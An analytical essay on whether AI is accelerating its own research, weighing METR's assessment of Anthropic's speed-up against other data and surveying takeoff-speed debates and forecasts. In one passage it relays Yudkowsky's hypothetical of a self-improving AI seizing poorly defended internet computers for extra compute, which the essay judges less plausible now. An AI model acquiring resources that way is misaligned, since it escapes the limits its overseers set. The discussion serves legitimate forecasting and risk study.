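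Several companies can also cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods and shared tools. Their combined R is 1.1. An improvement at one company helps the other, whose next improvement helps the first.

### What full automation would change

AI that matches human researchers is not enough to make the loop sustain itself. A company could replace its researchers with such AI, but if r were 0.7, each doubling would still take longer than the last. A shortage of experiments could have the same effect even if r were well above 1.

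Some models also don't require AI to reach parity with people. The conditions proposed by Cunningham and colleagues and by Burtsev depend on how strongly each improvement affects the next, and people can be part of that process. Tadepalli's model likewise allows acceleration to continue while people still have tasks to do. AI systems might also sustain acceleration only in a narrow area. Cunningham and colleagues think a loop could speed up work on optimising algorithms while AI improved much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

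More or better chips could also strengthen a weak software loop. An AI company with better products earns more money, which it can spend on chips for further research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds loops in which AI improves chip technology or chip production, and argues that these could drive an explosion even if the software loop alone could not. Such loops would be delayed by the time needed to make new chips or build factories, and including them means no longer assuming that computing power is fixed.

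Full automation would strengthen the software loop because more of the research workforce would improve as AI improves. Suppose that people, AI researchers and experiments each take a third of a company's research budget. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, one more index point makes the AI researchers worth 15 to 30% more, which raises total research effort by 5 to 10%. If AI then takes over the people's share, the same point raises total effort by 10 to 20%. The loop needs a rise of about 15% to sustain itself, so replacing the last human researchers might be enough or might fall just short.

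## Has AI progress changed as systems approached human research ability?

If AI is already strengthening the improvement loop, progress should have sped up as AI systems took on more of the research. Faster progress alone doesn't prove that AI is the cause, because companies have also bought more chips and hired more people, and one good idea can produce a much better model without changing how fast the next ones arrive. Better evidence of a new phase would be faster progress that lasts over several models, begins as AI does more of the work, and exceeds what the extra chips and staff can explain.

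Even this could be a one-time increase in the rate of progress. If the law of growth had changed, the rate would keep rising as AI improved, and a sustained rise takes longer to detect.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR inside access to study its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because it uses AI heavily in its research. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

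### METR's assessment

Anthropic invited METR to do the work. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and that METR had "complete independence" to reach its own conclusions (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

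Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR produced the estimate. The project ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time researchers. The researchers interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

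METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, Anthropic's earlier estimate without the newest models | 1.7 times |
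| AECI, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's progress sped up to an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

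The unreleased models matter because a single large improvement can look like a faster trend. Suppose a company normally gains 10 points a year, then makes a discovery worth an extra 10. It gains 20 points that year but returns to 10 the next. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit this pattern, with a jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. The newer, unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend because they continue the steeper trend. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. A few months is a short period from which to infer a lasting change.

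METR says its estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. The estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated how much the models' real-world effects were growing. The models also already score so well on Anthropic's benchmarks that the tests can't register much further improvement.

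### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so compute growth can't explain the speed-up. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, podcast host Rodriguez says that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it has lasted so long. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026 it attributed most of the speed-up to AI, perhaps about 80%, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain.

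If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, it accounts for a smaller share of total progress. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20. If AI accounts for 8 of the extra 10 points, Anthropic would still gain 12 a year without it. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it, which is a very large effect but less than a doubling.

No one can observe how fast Anthropic would have advanced without AI. A comparison would need a second company that had the same chips, staff and ideas but didn't use AI for research. Some causes of progress also overlap. If AI makes experiments easier to run, managers may give them more computing power, and it isn't clear how much of the resulting progress to attribute to AI and how much to the extra computing power.

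In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks what a doubling in the pace of AI progress due to AI would imply for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. She notes that models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute 5 points a year. If the total doubles to 20 while training compute still contributes 5, algorithms must contribute 15, three times as much as before. If algorithms had originally supplied two thirds of the progress, they would need to contribute 2.5 times as much.

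Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for how much AI has sped up algorithmic progress, because both the total speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must have increased by the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. She raises her estimate to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. She compares this to every researcher at Anthropic having ten days for each day that passes outside.

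The result depends heavily on labour's share of algorithmic progress. If that share were two thirds instead of half, the same gain would require only about 3 to 5 times as much labour, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

A sceptic could also reverse Cotra's argument. If AI is unlikely to make researchers ten times as fast, it is less likely to have doubled Anthropic's progress. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that the company's AI was making staff even four times as fast at everything they do. Anthropic has built much better models since then, so this is not a direct contradiction. But resolving the dispute depends heavily on evidence about the researchers' actual work, and most of that evidence is confidential.

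### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say only that it had seen this evidence and how far its conclusions depended on it.

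McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean outsiders can't judge METR's 80% figure. Even full access might not settle the question, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

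METR reports finding no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Because of the redactions, readers have little basis for deciding which of those views to trust.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can be an effective check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It did criticise them, which is some evidence of independence, though outsiders can't tell whether it would have been more critical without this pressure.

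### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

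In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its tests were saturating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the twofold threshold.

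In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling due to AI. By early November it was telling prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. In the 9 November documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

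These statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. The November decision therefore shows that the company now takes the possibility seriously enough to act on it before its released models clearly pass the test, but it isn't an independent measurement that confirms METR's estimate.

### Did the whole field speed up?

Epoch's index shows a less dramatic change, with progress speeding up in 2024 and then continuing at about the same rate. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Epoch's later estimate, using data up to September 2026, is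 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose at about 16 points a year.

Progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024, when studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Something other than AI's help with research must have caused most of that increase, so another near-doubling at Anthropic could also have other causes. Unlike the 2024 increase, the 2025 increase coincided with much heavier use of AI in research, which suggests but does not establish that AI contributed to it.

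Epoch's index has risen steadily since late 2025, which is also puzzling if AI began to accelerate research strongly then. This may be partly because of what the indexes measure. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear account of the difference, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other multi-step agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch's. He gives Anthropic's index more weight because those coding skills matter more for a feedback loop. They are also the skills that companies can most easily train and test automatically, so they may improve faster than research ability as a whole.

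Epoch's figures also omit Anthropic's newest internal models. And a company that starts behind can improve faster than the field's best score while it catches up. For example, if the best score rises from a competitor's 150 to 165 while the company goes from 140 to 165, the company gains 25 points but the field gains only 15. None of these explanations is enough to dismiss METR's result, but they make it risky to assume that AI research everywhere is going twice as fast.

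### Code, automation and self-reports

Anthropic has published much larger numbers about its own work. According to Tom's Hardware, the company claims that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into its products and systems, and that a typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. These figures are unaudited, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

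Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, considers how other work limits the benefit of faster coding. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every project needs the two in fixed proportions. If coding took no time at all, they could finish twice as many projects, and would write only twice as much code.

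An eightfold rise in code therefore means that the proportions of coding and other work have changed. Engineers may be writing longer programs or testing ideas that once didn't seem worth the effort. More tests can help, but the extra ideas are probably less promising than the ones they would have tested anyway. If coding and other work were equally important and could partly replace each other, eight times as much code with no increase in other work would produce about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of 8).

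In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to its R&D Automation Index. "Leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision, one level below full autonomy. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index could be too high if Claude tends to overrate its contribution.

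Taken at face value, the rise is very fast. But if the work that Claude leads took no human time and people did the other 74% at their old speed, Anthropic would get only about 1.35 times as much research done. A larger increase would require AI to speed up the work that people still lead. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement to METR that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting researchers rather than working autonomously.

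In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the whole company.

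The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but respondents estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. People may use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, which adds to their output without adding as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies showing that people misjudged how much AI helped them.

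Experiments can check these beliefs, but they have problems too. A researcher can compare how long developers take on tasks with and without AI. When METR (2026) tried to continue this kind of study, developers were increasingly unwilling to include the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The study therefore probably underestimated how much AI helps, whereas self-reports often overestimate it. Fair comparisons will probably get harder to find as people depend more on AI.

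Outside evaluators need to measure the research itself, for example by tracking how long it takes to reach a fixed result with a fixed amount of computing power. They also need to publish enough for others to repeat the analysis. METR had much of the necessary access but was not free to publish.

### Which research abilities still fall short?

AI systems now do most of the engineering well enough that their weaknesses are mainly in other parts of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

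Two cases can't establish a general rate of failure, and researchers who have already answered a question may be unusually hard to satisfy. Companies have also released better models since the study. It is still valuable because people who knew the subject judged the research as a whole. An agent can write correct code, run every experiment successfully and still produce a paper that a specialist wouldn't accept. Most automatic tests wouldn't detect this.

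OpenAI's results point to a similar weakness on more clearly defined work. *Research acceleration* (2026) says that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. An agent may save someone a lot of time, but they can't treat it as an extra researcher if they have to keep checking on it. As Naam points out, the tasks that OpenAI's models can do reliably without help are much shorter.

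METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they had seen early signs of this ability and that AI might soon have it.

AI systems are closest to human ability at executing research tasks. They are further from it at choosing which questions are worth asking, recognising when an apparently successful result is wrong, and completing long projects without help. These abilities are also harder to train, because it is much easier for a program to check whether code runs than whether an experiment was a good idea.

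If METR's estimate is about right, Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while its AI still could not understand its own design or replace the people who built it. The speed-up came mainly from making human researchers faster.

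## How quickly would AI move beyond human level?

Estimates of takeoff speed, the time AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it, range from seconds to centuries. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

Forecasters disagree partly about when a takeoff begins. They might measure from when AI can write all of a company's code, when it can do all of the company's research, or when a program begins to improve itself without stalling. The same events could count as a three-year takeoff from one starting point and a six-month takeoff from another.

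### Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff

An AI that improves its own thinking can use each gain to look for the next. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, argued that this process should either die out quickly or accelerate until people can't follow it. For people to keep up, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

He also described how a slow AI might suddenly speed up. Suppose an AI runs on 1,000 processors, and the improvements it has planned for itself will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents new ones, and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the improvements will take five years instead of fifty. Each later improvement also has more effect, because it runs on all the extra hardware.

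Yudkowsky expected another jump once AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook. He guessed that AI would gain this ability at about human level, so reaching that level is a turning point in this version of his argument.

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's equation for compound growth allows any growth rate, with no line between slow and fast. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with growth faster than exponential, but even that can look steady for a long time. If each doubling of software efficiency takes 97% as long as the one before, the tenth doubling still takes about three quarters as long as the first. If the first takes six months, people would see more than four years of fairly steady progress while the software became 1,000 times as efficient. A gradual takeoff therefore requires less exact conditions than Yudkowsky suggested,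 at least for the early part of a takeoff. Another commenter pointed out that people will do all the early work of improving the AI, which ties its initial progress to a human pace.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to explain what determines the speed of a chain reaction. In that reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged only after a delay, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the delayed ones, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

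Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff because he thinks self-improving AI would have high returns and short delays. He assumes that it could gain a great deal by doing better computer science than its inventors, using computers it already had or could rent instead of waiting for new chip factories. He also assumes that these gains would continue until it was far more capable than people.

His evidence for high returns comes largely from human evolution. Natural selection cannot plan ahead, but it kept producing more intelligent ancestors of modern humans without each step taking ten times as long as the last. He also thinks people are far from the best possible design, since most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This is good evidence that there is room for improvement above human level, but much weaker evidence about how long AI researchers would take to achieve it.

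The sudden gain in computing power also looks less likely than it did in 2008. Companies already run their best models in enormous data centres, so an AI would struggle to find 10,000 times as much computing power elsewhere.

Yudkowsky measured the time to superintelligence from the point when an AI begins a series of self-improvements that does not level off, whether or not the AI has reached human level by then. He allowed that this might take anything from seconds to years.

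### Hanson's case for gradual, shared progress

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the subject online with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that makes tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can "take over the world". Hanson agreed that tools can improve one another rapidly for a while, but he thought such bursts usually run out. He counted at most three in history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

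The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to carrying out such a plan. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a large head start on the rest of the industry, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson observed that the tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

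Hanson also wrote that one competitor is more likely to gain a large lead when success depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. Competitors stay closer together when information leaks, when they share standards and when they buy from one another. He thought the winners of the farming and industrial transitions were less dominant than those of earlier transitions mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

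Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's list should include how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Engelbart's team differs in this respect from a company whose product can do its research.

Hanson expects a gradual transition, but not necessarily a slow one. As Yudkowsky describes Hanson's view, AI would at first do a small part of the economy's thinking, then a growing share as it became cheaper. Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double, whereas at 3% growth it takes more than twenty years. He expected this to happen through computer simulations of scanned human brains. Astral Codex Ten notes that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, which makes his route less likely, but his argument about small insights and leaks also applies to machine learning.

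Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. This short lead fits Hanson's view, but it would matter more during a takeoff. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

### How wide is the human range?

Some people expect AI to pass human level almost at once. They argue that the least and most intelligent people have brains of nearly the same design, so the human range might be a tiny part of the range of possible intelligence. On this view, AI would not spend years as a mediocre researcher before becoming an excellent one.

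Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replied that the most intelligent people may have copies of the same brain design that work better, rather than better-designed brains. She imagined someone with a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can go at hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. The owner is also building a car from scratch, which isn't yet as fast as the slowest rocket car. The owner might expect that once the new car reaches two miles per hour, it will soon go at hundreds.

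A small fault might separate a cognitively impaired person from a brilliant one, but an AI at the impaired person's level would not contain a hidden design for brilliance. Similarly, a slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which someone could fix in an afternoon because the design work is already done. Turning the first car that can go two miles per hour into a rocket car might take two centuries.

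Grace also gave an evolutionary reason for differences in intelligence. Harmful mutations keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them, which would produce a range of abilities however hard it was to design a better brain. She argued that the range is therefore little evidence of how hard that would be, unless the harm from a typical mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain.

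As another example, Grace noted that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI did not quickly surpass living people after surpassing dead ones. A commenter objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, the most important thing. Grace replied that this was her point, because brains can look alike and still differ in ways that matter.

The same commenter suggested that AI developers might quickly make better copies of an existing design. Grace thought this unlikely, since the best AI at any time is the best anyone has managed to make, and a well-funded project would probably have fixed the easy faults. A company might still get a sudden improvement if it found a fault in its training pipeline that had been holding back all its models.

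Computers took thirty years to cross the range of human ability in chess. The program Mac Hack won a tournament game against an amateur in 1967, and Deep Blue became the first computer to beat the world champion in a match when it defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess alone can't establish how long AI will take to cross the human range in AI research, but thirty years is hard to reconcile with the idea that the range is trivially narrow because human brains are similar.

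### Chimpanzees and thresholds

Grace's reply doesn't apply directly to a comparison between species, because a chimpanzee is not a faulty copy of a human. Yudkowsky noted that people share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and that the two brains have similar anatomy. The human brain is three or four times as large. Yet only people have done anything like landing on the moon. A few modest changes to an AI might likewise take it past a threshold and make it far more capable.

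*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, makes the same argument. It points out that human ancestors' brains improved gradually, but the results eventually differed enormously. A smooth rise in test scores therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in what AI can do.

Yudkowsky called the comparison only a light suggestion of a threshold, because the two lineages had been separate long enough for many complex adaptations to build up. Christiano's objection, that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness in technology, applies here too.

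Size alone doesn't seem to be the threshold either. If Anyone Builds It compares GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, with GPT-4, which came out about four years later and had 1,200 times as many, according to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion. The models improved greatly, but a fourfold increase in size doesn't have to produce a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. The page says nobody knows which changes were decisive in human evolution or how close AI is to a similar threshold. It adds that AI systems have had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so the thresholds that mattered for people may not matter for AI.

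People might owe most of their success to large numbers of them sharing knowledge over centuries. Chimpanzees can't pass on knowledge as well as people can, and there are far fewer of them. If the moon landing depended mainly on this sharing, it is weaker evidence of the power of an individual brain. An AI that already had language and libraries could not make the same gain again.

Yudkowsky replied that people may have gone only a little way past this threshold. They can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another, whereas AI systems could copy skills and even whole researchers. But he also gave a counterargument, that most of the benefit could come from being able to share knowledge at all. A thousand individuals who could pass on 1% of their knowledge might achieve more than a hundred million who could pass on none, while a thousand who could pass on everything might still achieve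 less than a hundred million who could pass on 1%.

He thought the printing press was evidence against this, since it seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing. He also doubted that every important threshold lies in the past, because people still can't rewrite their own minds or add more hardware to them. That is a fair reason to expect further thresholds, but not to expect one at human parity. AI might cross one well before it matches the best researchers, or long afterwards.

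### Why progress might slow at parity

Once AI matches the best human experts, it has no one better to copy. Tomasik compares it to a company that has caught up with the market leader.

Human data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a system that outperforms them. Good tests may become harder to find too.

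AI can avoid some of these limits by learning from tasks with checkable answers, as models already do in mathematics and programming. This can work above human level because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a person can use a program to check a proof they could never have written.

Go is the clearest example of AI moving straight past the best human players, even though it had no stronger player to imitate. In 2016 AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol. The next year AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. Chess programs also kept improving after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

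AI research only partly shares the fixed rules and instant results of these games. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend on slower and more expensive feedback, which may require physical experiments. They also think AI could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general. AI could therefore surpass people at writing and testing code without pausing at human level, but slow down at choosing what to work on, because those choices are harder to check.

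### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about these questions for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They held the interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025 and published the results in March 2026. They had invited 182 people. They found seven of the participants through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofit organisations.

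Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even so, 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Participants mentioned limited computing power in 11 interviews and limited data in five. Believing that recursive self-improvement will work is compatible with doubting that it will be explosive, and many of these researchers seem to have held both views.

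The main division was between companies and universities. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Each group knew some things better than the other and had its own reasons for bias. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academics described scepticism as part of their professional culture, and one PhD student said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion risked ridicule. Others pointed out that strong believers tend to join the companies, which also have investors to impress.

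Fifteen participants separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. One PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical in their data. A company researcher expected that human time would stop limiting progress once models could rank their own answers well enough.

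Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies that built AI capable of AI research to keep it for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release it. If the first group is right, the leaks Hanson describes might happen more slowly than they have so far.

The sample was not random, and people who already had strong views may have been more likely to accept the invitation, so the study is better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how common each opinion is. It is also somewhat out of date. Participants described AI that could handle programming tasks of one or two hours, while a year later Chan and colleagues reported AI handling research tasks that would take an expert hours to days. This makes it harder to doubt that AI can carry out research, but it doesn't settle whether AI can choose good ideas.

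### Forecasts in months and years

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, built the *AI Futures Model* (2025) to estimate takeoff speed in detail. The model begins with an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace all of a company's programmers. AI then has to develop research taste, meaning good judgement about what to study, which experiments to run and what to learn from them. It reaches human parity when its taste matches the best human researcher's and it can do all of a company's AI research. The endpoint is superintelligence, defined as AI that, on virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best people by twice as much as they lead the median professional.

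Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in less than three years. These periods include the time from automating coding to reaching parity. From parity onwards, the simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until the company gets more computing power.

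Much depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. In 38% of the simulations, better taste alone made each doubling of research speed shorter than the last. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. In the group's earlier model, each took only about 70% as long as the one before. The group became less confident of a fast takeoff mainly because it now bases its estimate of how quickly taste will improve on data about how quickly AI has crossed the human range on various measures. This gives Grace's side some indirect support.

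The full forecast is faster than these figures alone imply because the model also accounts for a growing supply of chips. Lifland then raised the model's chance of a takeoff in under three years from 43% to 60%, partly because AI might speed up chip production and the wider economy. The forecasters say many of their inputs are intuitive guesses. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on when AI will reach the earlier milestones.

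In September 2026 Chan and colleagues published a broader assessment. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They describe the familiar loop in which AI systems enlarge their own research workforce. They identify four factors that could slow this loop: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time, such as training runs.

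Chan and colleagues also estimate how large the AI workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI agents produced an average of about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that took up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per task gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if they allow for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

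They then calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if the returns to research stayed at the average of published estimates for three areas of AI. The first doubling of software efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

The calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data. Chan and colleagues share the concern that past growth in computing power inflates estimates of the returns, and add that economists have tested such models mainly on growth of a few percent a year. They conclude that the evidence is preliminary and mixed but consistent with an intelligence explosion. Two of them, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had already argued that an explosion was plausible, so the paper isn't wholly independent of the earlier work.

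The calculation may also be too cautious in starting at roughly today's pace, since millions of AI researchers might speed up research as soon as they began work.

| Forecast | When the clock starts | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | AI begins self-improvement that does not level off | Time to superintelligence | Seconds to years |
| Hanson, as Yudkowsky describes him | AI equivalent to people enters the economy | Eventual doubling time of the economy | A month to a year |
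| Lifland, in the AI Futures Project forecast | AI can replace a company's programmers | Time to superintelligence | 30% chance of under one year, 60% of under three |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does all the AI research | Time until progress is ten times as fast | About 1.5 years if returns hold up |

### One parity date, several takeoffs

Suppose AI reaches human parity on 1 January 2030 and counts as far beyond human level once its software has become about 1,000 times as efficient, which takes ten doublings. This threshold is arbitrary, since nobody knows how much efficiency superintelligence would require. The table shows when AI would reach the threshold under different assumptions.

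| After parity | Time for ten doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research immediately becomes five times as fast, and each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last | 3.5 months | April 2030 |
| The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the last | 17.5 months | June 2031 |
| The same, but no doubling can take less than three months | 32 months | August 2032 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | October 2033 |
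| The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 20% longer than the last | 117 months | September 2039 |

The AI starts out equally capable in every case, but the dates differ by more than nine years because the cases vary in how much research speeds up immediately, whether later improvements get easier or harder to find, and whether each improvement has to wait for a training run. The 20% figure comes from the AI Futures Project's median case, which concerns research speed rather than software efficiency. The last row therefore illustrates the effect of slower doublings and is not the group's forecast.

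Changing the starting point would change the takeoff speed but none of these dates. If AI had replaced the company's programmers in January 2028, a forecaster who measured from that date would add two years to every row. The shortest takeoff would last more than two years instead of three and a half months.
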